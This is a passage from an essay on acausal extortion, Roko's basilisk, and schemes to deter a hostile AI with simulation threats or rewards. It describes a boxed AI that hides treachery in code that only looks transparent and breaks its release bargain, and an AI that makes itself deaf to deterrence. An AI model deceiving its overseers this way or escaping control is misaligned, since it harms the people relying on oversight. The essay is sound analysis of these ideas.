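Let *t* be the chance that a target believes in the threat when it is real, *f* the chance that he believes in it when it is empty, and *g* the amount by which his help would raise the agent's chance of existing. Assume that he helps if he believes in the threat and refuses if he doesn't. A real threat then raises the agent's chance of existing by *t* × *g*, and an empty one raises it by *f* × *g*. Making the threat real adds only

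(*t* − *f*) × *g*.

Suppose the agent has a 9% chance of existing if the target refuses and an 11% chance if he helps, so *g* is 0.02. The target has a 55% chance of believing a real threat and a 50% chance of believing an empty one. The agent's chance of existing is then 0.09 + 0.50 × 0.02, or 0.100, with an empty threat and 0.101 with a real one.

An updateless agent found punishment worthwhile if it cost a smaller share of the value of existing than 1 − *a*/*b*, where *a* and *b* were its chances of existing without the punishment and with it. Here that share is just under 1%. (As before, the agent always has somebody to punish, because a few other people will refuse whatever happens.) The result is very different for other kinds of target:

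| Target | *t* | *f* | Agent's chance of existing, empty threat | Agent's chance of existing, real threat | Largest loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can always tell | 1 | 0 | 9% | 11% | 18.2% |
| Can barely tell | 0.55 | 0.50 | 10% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| Believes every threat | 1 | 1 | 11% | 11% | 0 |
| Believes no threat | 0 | 0 | 9% | 9% | 0 |

A target who believes every threat is the most useful to the agent. But he would help whether or not the agent actually punished anyone, so he gives it no more reason to punish than a target who believes no threats.

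Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in his 2014 comment, which Raemon quotes at length in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023). Yudkowsky compares the threat to a prisoner's dilemma played once. Each player would most like to betray a partner who cooperates because he expects cooperation in return. They can cooperate despite this temptation only if each knows a great deal about how the other thinks. For an agent like Roko's, betrayal would mean frightening people into helping and then not punishing those who refused.

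The players in a prisoner's dilemma have a good reason to learn about each other, since both gain if they cooperate, but the target of a threat has no such reason, because studying the threatener closely enough could only give the threatener a motive to punish him. Yudkowsky thought that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to become the target of such a threat, even on purpose. He added that there were other obstacles, which he would not describe in case somebody found a way round them. Nobody can assess those undisclosed obstacles, but the argument about knowledge doesn't depend on them.

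### Guesses that would have been the same anyway

Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, has applied similar reasoning to bargains. Suppose some people have locked up an agent that wants only to make paperclips. They could release it in return for half of the universe it would then control. They study its code without fully understanding it and estimate a 50% chance that it would keep its word. On average, that would get them a quarter of the universe, which seems better than waiting for somebody else's agent to take everything, so they let it out.

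Soares expects the agent to break its word and keep the whole universe. Its jailers could not have detected a plan to cheat them, so they would have released it either way. Keeping its word would therefore gain it nothing and lose it half of its paperclips. The jailers may be better than chance at telling trustworthy agents from treacherous ones in general, but this agent only cares whether they would have noticed treachery in *its* code.

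An agent that wanted the bargain could try to make its code easy to understand. Soares points out that it would gain even more by making the code only *look* easy to understand. It might include a few obscure parts, keep its promises to anyone clever enough to understand those parts, and cheat everyone else.

The program Bob could fool Alice with an empty threat if she read only part of his code. Suppose the code has 10,000 lines. Line 40 makes him burn the cabin of anyone who refuses to pay, and line 9,312 cancels line 40. If Alice stops reading at line 40, she pays $1,000 to prevent a fire that Bob would never have started. In the original example, she had read all of the code, so he could not fool her. Roko's donors could not read the AI's code because nobody had written it.

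A commenter on Raemon's post asked why the agent could not punish people if this made them even slightly more likely to cooperate. The commenter is partly right, because under the formula any amount by which *t* exceeds *f* is enough if the punishment takes few enough resources. Suppose an agent has about a 10% chance of existing and one donor's help would add one in a billion to that chance. If the donor could tell real threats from empty ones perfectly, threatening him would be worth up to one part in 100 million of the value of existing. If *t* exceeded *f* by only one in a thousand, it would be worth up to one part in 100 billion. A very powerful agent might be able to punish one person for less than that.

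So the agent's reason to punish him depends on whether his belief responded at all to what the agent would really do. Soares considered the corresponding question for the paperclip agent, which is whether it would give its jailers even a single star system, roughly one part in 10²⁴ of the resources within its reach. He thought it would not, because it could study what the jailers had examined, see that they had looked in the wrong place, and become almost certain that its plans had not affected their decision. For it to refuse, its remaining doubt would have to be smaller than the chance of 80 coin tosses all landing heads. Soares says this is only his guess, and nobody is in a position to test it.

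The agent could also avoid the problem by punishing only refusers whose records show that they would have recognized an empty threat. The other refusers would have refused even under a harsher policy, so sparing them would not reduce the agent's chance of existing. The agent might misread a few records, but it has strong reason to read them carefully if punishing people takes a lot of resources, and little reason to threaten anyone if the records are useless.

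### Could a simple argument be enough?

A forum post of April 2026, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, disputes the claim that people would need to know the agent in detail. According to the post, nearly all of a superintelligent mind would be irrelevant to the decision to punish, and the part that matters is an argument short enough for a human to follow. If the agent and its target both follow it, they should reach the same conclusion. The agent could not go through the reasoning for show and then ignore the result, because if ignoring it is rational, the target was wrong about what the argument proved.

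This is partly right. Somebody can predict that a calculator will display 4 for 2 + 2 without knowing how it is wired, but he knows that it is a calculator and that it works. The target would need to know that the agent acts on this particular argument and that nothing else in its mind overrides the conclusion, as line 9,312 overrode line 40. He would also need to know that he had followed the argument correctly.

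People who have studied the argument disagree about where it leads. In the 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers, most respondents rejected it and a few accepted it, so they can't all have reproduced the agent's reasoning. A frightened reader might be one of the few who got it right, but he would probably have been just as frightened if he had got it wrong. His fear therefore doesn't show the agent that he could tell correct reasoning from a mistake.

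The argument is also incomplete without facts about its targets. Whether punishing them is worthwhile depends on whether they can tell a real threat from an empty one, which we can't determine by reasoning about the agent alone.

These obstacles protect people because people know so little about the agents they imagine. They would do less to protect one advanced AI from another if each could read the other's code. Another commenter on Raemon's post agreed that such threats probably don't work between humans and AIs, but worried about what might happen once AIs can understand one another.

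### Agents with opposite demands

A target also has to know what the threatener wants. Roko's donors thought they knew, but a donor who can imagine one rival to Roko's agent can imagine many more, each with its own demands.

A contributor to *Who's afraid of acausal trades* describes someone who leaves an apple in a certain spot, hoping that a distant being who wants an apple there will give money to his favourite charity. But about half of the beings who care about the apple may want it *not* to be there, and they might support the "Puppy-Kicking Foundation" instead. He can't tell which kind is more common, and the contributor thinks the question is too unimportant to investigate.

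The usual reply is that the target should give each possibility its proper weight. The LessWrong wiki page *Acausal trade* says that an agent has to infer some probability that a suitable partner exists, and can then divide its efforts among possible partners in proportion to these probabilities. A man with ten free hours might spend six on something one partner would value and four on something another would.

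Dividing resources among several possible agents works better for favours than for threats, because a partner may return half a favour, while a threatener can punish anyone who obeys only halfway. Suppose three possible agents each demand that a man give all his savings to a different laboratory. The chances that they will exist and punish him if he refuses are five, three and two in a million. If he obeys the first, his total chance of punishment falls from ten in a million to five in a million. If he divides his savings among the three laboratories, it stays at ten. Obeying the first also gains him nothing if there is a five in a million chance that a fourth agent will exist and punish him for doing so.

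These numbers would help him only if he had a reason to choose them. The April 2026 post argues that he does, because an agent like Roko's, unlike the gods in Pascal's wager, might appear on his own planet within a few decades, and almost any such agent would presumably want to exist. That distinction is fair, and it gives him grounds to take the agent more seriously than an arbitrary god. But it doesn't tell him what to do with his savings, because several laboratories might each build an agent that wants to exist, and helping one laboratory may let it overtake the others.

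The post suggests that the agents could solve this problem by coordinating. People developed timeless decision theory largely to explain how agents can cooperate without communicating, so agents that can compete for influence over the past should also be able to agree on a joint demand. For instance, they might all punish anyone who failed to speed up AI research of any kind, and share the benefit.

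But they might also agree not to threaten anybody. In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch suggests asking which principles a great many distant civilisations would find agreeable, rather than fixating on a deal with one hostile partner. He thinks this would look rather like ordinary moral philosophy. The April 2026 post replies that such principles might protect only those able to take part in the agreement, just as people agree among themselves how to treat animals without consulting the animals.

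Nobody knows what these agents would agree on, if anything. Someone who guesses that they want faster research would make the same guess if they had agreed on slower research or on leaving everyone alone. Coordination turns many threateners into one, but the target still can't tell what they want or whether they would carry out the threat.

### Harming someone who cannot know what is wanted

The objection from rival agents leaves a further worry. Suppose one possible agent would punish a man for giving money to a laboratory and another would punish him for keeping it, and each has a one in a million chance of existing and doing so. He has no reason to prefer either choice, but he still seems to face a one in a million chance of punishment whichever he makes. This frightens people who have followed the argument so far.

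Whether he should worry depends on why either agent would punish him. Suppose he decides to keep his money because the two threats balance. The first agent wanted him to keep it, so it has no complaint. The second wanted him to give it away, but its threat did not change his choice. He could not tell whether that threat was empty, so he would have made the same choice if it had been. A policy of punishing people like him would therefore use the second agent's resources and gain it nothing. If he had given the money away, the first agent would have been in the same position. So if the agents punish people only to influence them, the one-in-a-million probability was too high for both threats.

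Courts often convict people who did not know the law, partly because people would otherwise try not to find out what it was. People can look up a law, so punishing ignorance gives them a reason to do so. An agent might want to discourage deliberate ignorance in the same way, but the man has nowhere to look up what the second agent wants.

Some agents might hurt the target for other reasons, such as because they enjoy cruelty or were given badly written instructions. But he has no particular reason to think that either giving money to the laboratory or keeping it would make this less likely.

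This also applies to the fear that merely reading the argument puts a person in danger. For people who have never heard of Roko's agent, *t* and *f* are both zero. Someone who reads about the agent and becomes frightened may raise both to 50%, but the difference between them is still zero. He would be worth threatening only if he could also tell whether the agent would carry out its threat.

Agents with no causal connection to the target could not even know that he had read the argument. A forum post in a series also called *Acausal trade* points out that such agents have only a statistical picture of other beings, so an unusual person can't make himself known to them. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that people on Earth build later, which could find his old forum posts, though those posts would also show how little he knew about the agent.

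Critch, who has proved theorems about when acausal trade is possible, says he does not believe that the subject contains any powerful dangerous ideas that stand up to careful reasoning. Raemon argues that even if there were an exception, thinking about it would presumably do more harm than good. Learning about most dangers helps people protect themselves, but a person who learned to distinguish real threats from empty ones would increase *t* − *f*, and so give the agent a reason to punish him that it did not have before.

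### Readers who cannot stop worrying

This question distresses some readers. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote in 2023 that about once a month a new user posted about their fear of Roko's basilisk or something similar. Other users would explain why there was nothing to fear, and the new user would ask about a special case the explanation had not covered. In Raemon's experience no amount of explanation satisfied these people, because they always suspected they had misunderstood something. One reader who had worried for about ten months replied that Critch's post, which he knew was meant to comfort people like him, had made the idea a bit more frightening.

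Raemon thinks many of them are caught in a loop where worrying produces more worry. Some may have been anxious for an unrelated reason and attached the anxiety to this idea. He advises them not to make themselves settle every objection before they stop. He suggests finding something else interesting to think about, getting enough sleep and exercise, and spending time with friends. If they want to discuss the idea, they could ask a friend to take it seriously for one or two conversations, preferably face to face, so that they understand it well enough to move on.

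He thinks anyone who keeps having intrusive thoughts about the idea should ask a psychiatrist about depression or anxiety. He guesses that one or the other contributes to more than 30% of cases where someone has been anxious about it for over a month. He also recommends therapy, and a commenter added that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to help.

Raemon admits that these are first guesses, and that he has not seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. Another commenter objected that advice about feelings is not an argument that the threat is empty. That is true, but the advice doesn't depend on winning that argument. Raemon says he knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously, and that they are not worried about these threats and mostly get on with their daily lives.

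## Threateners that exist elsewhere and make copies of the target

Carla, who rules a country in one branch and is a clerk in another, has no leverage over a target who does not care what happens to his counterpart. She could gain some by making copies of him. Suppose she knew him well enough before the branches split to build a million people with all his memories. She puts each copy in a replica of his living room, where a replica of the clerk asks to buy the house, and imprisons every copy that refuses. The target in the clerk's branch has worked out that she would do this. Every copy also remembers a lifetime of being the original, so he cannot tell whether he is one. If he refuses and is a copy, he will go to prison himself.

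The target and his copies have the same experiences, so he may know exactly how many copies Carla made and what she does to them, and still not know which of these people he is. This is called self-locating uncertainty. It gives him a reason to sell even if he is selfish and follows CDT, because if he is a copy, refusing will cause his own imprisonment. Carla can still gain only acausally, because only the original has a real house to sell and nothing she does to the copies can causally affect him.

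### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), describes a villain, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable station on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies, writes to tell him that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the station, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. It will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. The Force cannot harm Dr. Evil on the moon, but Elga argues that he should surrender because he should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or Dr. Evil.

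Elga defends the equal odds with a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and both people wake with the same experiences. The researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Whoever wakes has four possibilities to consider:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 5% | 45% |
| He is the duplicate | 5% | 45% |

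Elga derives these figures from three claims. On waking, the man should give heads a probability of 10%. If he then learned that he was Al, he should still give it 10%, so "Al and tails" must be nine times as likely as "Al and heads". The third claim, the controversial one, is that he should also give heads 10% if he learned instead that he was either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, so "duplicate and tails" must also be nine times as likely as "Al and heads". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since tails has 90% in all, each gets 45%. The remaining 10% also divides equally, giving each heads possibility 5%.

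To support the third claim, Elga changes the story so that the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, leaving the other in a coma. Before going to sleep, Al believed the coin had a 10% chance of landing heads. Elga thinks that waking gives Al no information about the coin, because someone with his memories was going to wake either way. If Al trusted his memory of being Al, he would have to conclude that the coin had landed heads, and the duplicate would wrongly conclude the same whenever it landed tails.

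Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, replies that Elga mistakes ignorance for knowledge of the odds. A roulette player has good reason to give each number the same probability, but nobody has good reason to put a precise probability on a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks uncertainty about who one is resembles uncertainty about the attack. In his example, a man rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. His neighbour knows this, but knows nothing about horses. At first she gives the die a one in six chance of having landed on two. When she hears him celebrating, she learns that the die landed on two only if the second horse won, and she has no idea how likely that horse was to win. In the coma case, waking up ties the coin to Al's identity in the same way.

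Weatherson would let Al treat the two possibilities alike by giving each the same *range* of probabilities, such as 20% to 80%. This would not help Dr. Evil much, since he would still have to surrender if torture were more than five times as bad for him as surrendering. He could safely ignore the message only if the range lay close to zero, and Weatherson gives no reason why it should.

Weatherson also shows that equal odds create a problem if there are infinitely many duplicates. Each duplicate would have to assign zero probability to being any particular one of them, and these zeros add up to zero, even though she is certain that she is one of them. Other critics accept equal odds but think Elga's argument for them is circular, because only someone who already assumed equal odds would be entitled to keep the probability of heads at 10% after waking in the coma case.

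Elga was not entirely comfortable with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his station beforehand with artificially sustained brains that share his experiences, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. If he had installed 98, then 100 people would now be reading the message, counting himself and the duplicate. Surrendering would lead to torture for 98 of them, while refusing would lead to torture only for the duplicate, so he should refuse. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil by making millions. Elga disliked the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on this "brain race".

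### If the threatener may not exist

Elga's principle compares only people within the same possible world, so it applies to Dr. Evil, who knows that his duplicate exists, but not to someone who has only imagined a threatener and doesn't know that any copy exists. Elga calls it absurd to apply the principle across worlds, since a person would then have to think it as likely as not that she was a brain in a vat in some very different world. The target therefore needs another rule to weigh a world with copies against a world without them.

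The philosopher Nick Bostrom named two assumptions about how a person should reason from her own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, or from some suitable class of them. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also treat her existence as evidence that there are many observers. If one possible world contains twice as many people she might be as another, taking her existence into account doubles the odds of the first world relative to the second.

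Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that a threatener exists, and that it has made a million copies of the target if it does. For now, let the class of observers contain only people with his exact experiences. Under the self-sampling assumption, the threatener's chance of existing stays at 0.001, and the target would almost certainly be a copy if it did exist. His chance of being a copy is

0.001 × (1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,001) ≈ 0.001.

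Under the self-indication assumption, the million copies count in favour of the threatener's existence, and his chance of being one of them is

(0.001 × 1,000,000) ÷ (0.001 × 1,000,001 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 0.999.

If giving in would cost him $1,000, then under the first rule he should do so only if the punishment would be worse than losing about $1 million. Under the second rule, he should give in if it would be worse than losing $1,001.

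Both rules have awkward consequences. Suppose one theory of the universe implies a trillion times as many people as another. Under the self-indication assumption, a philosopher could be almost certain that the larger theory was true without any astronomical evidence. The assumption also makes threats far too easy to invent. If somebody imagines a threatener that has a one in a billion chance of existing and would make a trillion copies, the target's chance of being a copy is again 0.999. But the same person can just as easily imagine a rival that makes a trillion copies and punishes those who give in.

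The self-sampling assumption offers only limited reassurance, because the target's chance of being a copy depends on the choice of reference class. Suppose the class also includes ten billion other people who exist whether or not the copies do. A randomly chosen member is then much more likely to have the target's experiences if a million people have them than if only he does. His having them is therefore strong evidence that the copies exist, and his chance of being one rises to about 0.999 under this assumption too. There is no agreed way to choose the class.

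The rules also agree if the threatener certainly exists. Suppose the many-worlds view is true, and the threatener is active in branches that make up a thousandth of the total weight. If the target counts each person in proportion to the weight of that person's branch, the copies outnumber the originals by 1,000 to one, and both rules give a probability of 0.999 that he is a copy. Whether he should count people this way is another open question.

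Under any of these rules, a target is at risk only if a threatener actually exists somewhere and makes copies of him. If none does, he cannot be a copy and can refuse without harm. The machine that nobody built therefore could not use this method, even against someone who reasons from the prior.

A threatener that exists elsewhere needs to know the target in great detail. Carla met the target before the branches split. An agent whose branch separated from his before he was born has no record of him, and if it made people at random until one matched, it could not expect to learn anything about him from what the match did. An agent in a later age might have his letters and photographs, but these would not tell it what he was experiencing on a particular afternoon. Like any threatener with a poorly informed target, a threatener elsewhere would also be wasting its effort on copies if he would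 fear them just as much when nobody had made any.

### Nelson's promise to a hostile AI

An AI would be a better target for this kind of threat, because people could copy its code exactly and it might be able to reason about the copies. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed on an internet mailing list that people could use such threats to deter an AI from killing everyone.

Nelson imagined two possible outcomes in 2040. In one, people build a friendly AI. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to calculate some quantity, C, to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to do so. Nelson would promise publicly in 2007 that, if the first outcome came about, he would ask the friendly AI in about 2050 to run a copy of the rogue AI that people might have built. The copy would have all the beliefs and observations that the real one would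 have had in 2040. He would switch the copy off before it had calculated C if it tried to destroy humanity, but let it finish if it rewrote itself to be friendly. A real rogue AI would have read about the promise on the internet, and could not be sure whether it was the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050.

The target here is an AI, and the threatener is a man in a future that, if the AI is real, did not happen. He can't harm the real rogue AI, which has a reason to hold back only because it can't tell that it is real.

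The strength of that reason depends on the rule the AI uses to estimate its chance of being a copy. Suppose it gives the two outcomes equal probability, and Nelson would run nine copies. Under the self-indication assumption, it has a 90% chance of being a copy, and more copies would raise this chance. Under the self-sampling assumption, with the reference class limited to minds like its own, the chance is 50% however many copies he runs.

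Nelson gave his AI a modest goal because a calculation done inside a simulation is still a real calculation, so a copy that gets to finish it has achieved something the original wants. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips might not count simulated ones. It would then reason that destroying humanity would be useful if the AI was real, and that nothing it did would matter if it was simulated. Similarly, one forum user said that a simulation of herself who shared her aims would willingly endure torture so that the original could succeed.

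Critics also pointed out that a rogue AI might want to calculate any of countless things, and Nelson could not simulate an AI for each. Others replied that he would only need to simulate a random sample of the AIs that people might have built, large enough for each AI to think it could be in the sample.

Nelson thought the plan had a small chance of working and was worth considering as a last line of defence. On the blog where he posted *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he listed ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it occurred to it that it could be in a simulation. Its builders, believing they were real, might have programmed it to assume that it was real too. It might have a goal that explicitly concerned things outside any simulation, or a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it. Or it might make many copies of itself in response, as Dr. Evil could have done. Nelson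 also doubted that Elga, if actually put in Dr. Evil's position, would say he would surrender.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the general idea anthropic capture. An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to please whoever might be running it. Bostrom remarked that a simulator who did not exist might restrain an AI better than a thick steel door. If there were no simulator, the AI would have spared people because of a mistake.

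### An AI that makes itself deaf

A forum user objected that the AI could act before Nelson did. As soon as it starts running, before it looks at the outside world, it could rewrite itself so that it could not understand such threats. Nelson's copy has the same code, so it would do the same. It could not understand his threat when he made it, like Schelling's target who has already left town.

Another user worked out when this would pay. Let *Pg* be the AI's chance of completing its calculation if it leaves the Earth alone, and *Pb* its chance if it converts the Earth into hardware. *Pb* is higher because nobody would be left to interfere. Let *Pn* be the probability it gives to not being in a simulation. An AI that goes on listening leaves the Earth alone and succeeds with probability *Pg*, whether it is real or a copy. A deaf AI converts the Earth. If it is real, it succeeds with probability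 *Pb*, but if it is a copy, Nelson switches it off. So the AI should make itself deaf only if

*Pb* × *Pn* > *Pg*.

If *Pb* is 0.95 and *Pg* is 0.90, *Pn* has to be above 0.947 for the AI to do better by making itself deaf. An AI that thought it had a 6% chance of being a copy would do better to keep listening. But if leaving people alive cut its chance of success to 0.50, it would make itself deaf unless it thought it had at least a 47% chance of being a copy.

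This calculation assumes that *Pn* is the same whether or not the AI makes itself deaf. But Nelson decides which AIs to copy, and he gains nothing by switching off a deaf one. If he would copy only those that listen, a deaf AI can be certain that it is real. *Pn* is then 1, and becoming deaf is worthwhile whenever *Pb* is greater than *Pg*. To prevent this, Nelson would have to promise to run and switch off deaf AIs as well, even after seeing that they were deaf. The AI would also have to expect this before reading anything he wrote, since it decides before looking at the outside world.

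### Ten planets for one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a version that relies on a reward. Suppose humanity builds an AI that shares its values, then settles a large part of the universe. Humanity could then use some of its resources to simulate many civilisations that are about to build AI. The simulations would be convincing enough that an AI that had just taken over one of these civilisations couldn't tell it was in a simulation.

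The simulators would watch whether the AI left people free on Earth, prevented anyone from building other dangerous AIs, and rewrote its own code so that it could never harm humanity. If it did all three, they would reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harmed people, or put effort into finding out whether it was in a simulation before rewriting its code, they would stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

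An AI in the real world that follows the same policy gives up one planet, the Earth, and can then take the rest of the universe. If *s* is the probability it gives to being in one of these simulations, and it wants as many planets as possible, it should spare humanity if

10 × *s* > 1 × (1 − *s*),

which means that *s* must be more than 1/11, or about 9%. Since the simulators pay in real planets, the deal should also interest an AI that cares nothing for simulated paperclips.

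Nelson would have switched off a copy that refused. Matolcsi says he is making the AI an offer and not a threat, because an AI that refuses is not punished and keeps its server. Most AIs in these simulations would be glad to have been created, and he wants all of them to be. His reasons are mainly moral, but he also suspects that a clever AI would refuse to give in to threats.

The offer looks more like Nelson's when the AI mostly wants to survive. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared humanity, and give it at most a 25% chance if it did neither. He compares these outcomes with the AI never having run at all, and even the lowest chance of survival is better for the AI than that.

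Sparing humanity might also lose the AI more than one planet, because avoiding wrecking the Earth while it built its first factories might delay its settlement of space by a year. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it no more than one part in 100 million of the resources within its reach. He thinks enough people would be willing to give up one part in ten million to save their families, so the simulators could still offer the AI more than it would lose. He does not claim that the plan would prevent killing during the takeover, because an AI in a hurry to defeat its rivals would not give up a nuclear strike that helped it win for the sake of a few planets.

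Soares doubts that an AI would stay unsure for long about whether it is in a simulation. He argues that the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, and that a real stock market responds to a superhuman trader in ways a simulation might be unable to fake. Matolcsi would require the AI to bind itself while it is still too young to run such tests. He adds that a young AI can't know how much computing power its simulators have, because the world outside might be different from the one it sees.

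### Seventy-five coin tosses

Matolcsi thinks of his plan as a bargain between branches. People in the branches where humanity succeeded give up planets, and in exchange the AIs in the branches where humanity failed leave people alive. How much the winners can offer depends on their share of the branches.

Soares objects that this share may be tiny. A person who gives humanity a 20% chance of success need not think that it succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from the present. She may think there is a 20% chance that it succeeds in nearly all of them and an 80% chance that it fails in nearly all of them, because the difficulty of the problem has already settled the matter. If humanity is on course to fail, only a run of lucky accidents could save it. Soares considers a case where victory would take 75 quantum events that each had even odds. The winning branches would then have a weight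 of

(½)⁷⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²³.

Winners with a share *w* of the branches must offer more than (1 − *w*)/*w* planets to make giving up one planet worthwhile. With a share of 1/11 they must offer more than ten, and with a share of (½)³⁰ more than a billion. After 75 lucky events, they must offer about 4 × 10²². Soares concludes that they would struggle to secure a single star for the losers even if they offered everything they had.

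Matolcsi does not believe the odds are nearly that bad. He also argues that Soares has counted from the wrong starting point, because the winners could come from branches that split off 200 years ago, not only from those that split off today. Those earlier branches may have handled the problem better from the beginning, and their civilisation need only be similar enough to ours for somebody in it to think of the same plan. If the AI knows that many such civilisations succeed, the hopeless position of ours matters much less.

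This reply allows more possible winners but makes it harder for them to know whom they are bargaining with, a problem Soares had also raised. Perhaps 1% of branches survive, 1% end up full of paperclips, another 1% full of giant gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors can't easily find out what destroyed the others, so they don't know what to offer.

Matolcsi answers that the humans who succeed only need to simulate a fair sample of the AIs. Suppose humanity succeeds in half of the branches, and the AIs in the other half have 100 different goals, all equally common. In each branch where humanity succeeds, the humans simulate one AI with a goal drawn at random and give it ten planets' worth of whatever it wants. A paperclip AI is then one in 100 of the simulated AIs and one in 100 of the real ones, so it still has even odds of being in a simulation.

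The two men continued the argument in forum comments in 2024. Soares said that drawing a fair sample is much harder than it sounds. He compared it to gas that started in the corner of a box and has since spread out. It is easy to invent a plausible arrangement of the particles today, but almost impossible to find one that would return to the corner if everything ran backwards. Similarly, he argued, the winners can invent plausible histories that end in a hostile AI, but physics would produce hardly any of them from the beginning of the universe. The winners would therefore waste nearly all their planets on AIs that exist in no branch.

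Matolcsi replied that the AI can't tell which histories are physically real either. It notices the strength of gravity and its builders' names, but these details are as surprising in a real world as in an invented one. If humanity succeeds in half of the branches and runs two simulations in each, he thinks an AI should assign a two-thirds probability to being in a simulation, whatever details of this kind it notices. His figure is correct under both anthropic rules if all the branches exist. If only one future is real, the self-sampling assumption gives one-half when the reference class is limited to AIs of this kind.

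Soares argued that the AI should start from the simplest explanation of what it sees, which is that it lives in an ordinary physical world that began with the Big Bang. To believe that it is in a simulation, it has to suppose all this and also pick out one simulation from the enormous number that somebody might have run. Matolcsi thought that picking out the right computer on a distant planet was no harder than picking out the right one on Earth. Neither persuaded the other. Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide, and Soares said he would take the bet if they could agree on the judges and terms.

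### Would the winners pay?

A commenter on Matolcsi's post pointed out that the AIs could use the same strategy, which would lead to a contest like Elga's brain race, with planets at stake. An AI that had conquered the universe could also simulate young AIs and let them pursue their goals undisturbed. A young AI would then have to consider that it might be in one of those simulations, where sparing humanity would gain it nothing. If hostile AIs win much more often than people do, they can produce such simulations with fewer resources than people need to produce theirs.

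The commenter doubted that the race would happen, because an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all the branches can compare policies directly, without knowing which copy it is. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet in each branch where it is real and gains whatever the winners give it in the others. Ten planets in each of a million simulations count the same as ten million planets in one. Such an AI needs neither the self-sampling nor the self-indication assumption, only an estimate of the branches' weights and of how many planets the winners would give. Matolcsi accepts this in theory but would still run many simulations, in case the AI reasons more like an ordinary person and considers how likely it is to be a copy.

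The payment has to be believable to any kind of AI, and here the winners are in the same position as Roko's agent. By the time they can pay, their own AI has turned out well and their families are safe. Giving ten planets to a simulated AI cannot cause an AI in another branch to spare anybody. Winners who follow CDT will therefore keep the planets, even if they care deeply about the people in the other branches. Soares also expects they would have better uses for the planets. He guesses that one large civilisation is worth more than two of half the size, since people enjoy one another's company.

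Matolcsi foresaw that he might change his mind after a victory, so he wanted to commit himself now. Commenters asked how he could do that. One compared him to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich, and whose adult self ignores the vow. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult might well keep a solemn childhood promise to spend one part in 100 million of his fortune on action figures, and that he was asking no more than that of his future self. The commenter was not convinced, because people with a whole universe to fill might find good uses even for that fraction.

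An updateless winner would pay even without having made a vow, if the policy looked good before anyone knew how the branches would turn out. The commenter considered updateless decision theory the best approach so far but no longer fully endorsed it, and thought that people in the future would follow it only if they judged it right at the time. Another participant saw no reason to follow it, because he or she cared only about the world that turned out to be real.

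Another commenter thought that a young AI, unable to know whether the winners would keep their promise, would put the chance at about one half and still take the deal. If the winners are certain to run the simulations and the AI doubts only the promise, ten promised planets are worth five to it, and it should spare humanity if it thinks it has more than a one in six chance of being in a simulation. But winners who don't intend to keep the promise have little reason to run the simulations, so any doubt about the promise should also make the AI more confident that it is not in a simulation.

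## Refusing threats as a policy

Matolcsi made his AI an offer partly because he suspected that a clever AI would not give in to threats. A threatener gains nothing by threatening someone it knows will refuse, so a person might do better by refusing every threat, even if giving in to a particular threat would harm him less than refusing it.

### The blackmailer's program

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman who has information that would ruin both her and her target if published, costing each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless he pays her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once she starts it. She wants the money but doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay. He then gets a letter saying that the program is running.

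Followers of CDT and EDT both pay the blackmailer, since they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. She can predict this, so she blackmails them. A follower of FDT refuses, because he treats his decision as also determining her prediction. She sends letters to people who would pay, so if he refuses, she has probably foreseen it and left him alone.

Let *b* be the chance that she blackmails someone who would pay, and *r* the chance that she blackmails someone who would refuse. Refusing is the better policy if

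*r* × $1,000,000 < *b* × $1,000,

so she must blackmail refusers less than one-thousandth as often as payers. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she blackmails every payer and mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers. Refusers then lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000, so a follower of FDT refuses even with the letter in his hand. They add that he would pay if she made this mistake 0.011% of the time, but that must be a slip, because refusers would then lose only $110 on average. An error rate of 0.11%, with an average loss of $1,100, would fit their argument.

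This requires a very good predictor. If the blackmailer were as accurate as the driver who found the hitchhiker in the desert, who was right 99% of the time, refusers would lose $10,000 on average.

The blackmailer's fear of ruining herself doesn't guarantee that her predictions will be accurate enough to protect refusers. Suppose she can blackmail 10,000 people, of whom 100 would refuse. She collects $9.9 million from the payers, so she can afford to blackmail nine of the refusers by mistake. If she does, refusers lose $90,000 on average, while payers lose $1,000. If half of the 10,000 would refuse, she collects only $5 million and can afford four mistakes among 5,000 refusers, who then lose $800 on average. Unless she is an excellent predictor, refusing protects people only if many of them do it.

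### A change that comes too late

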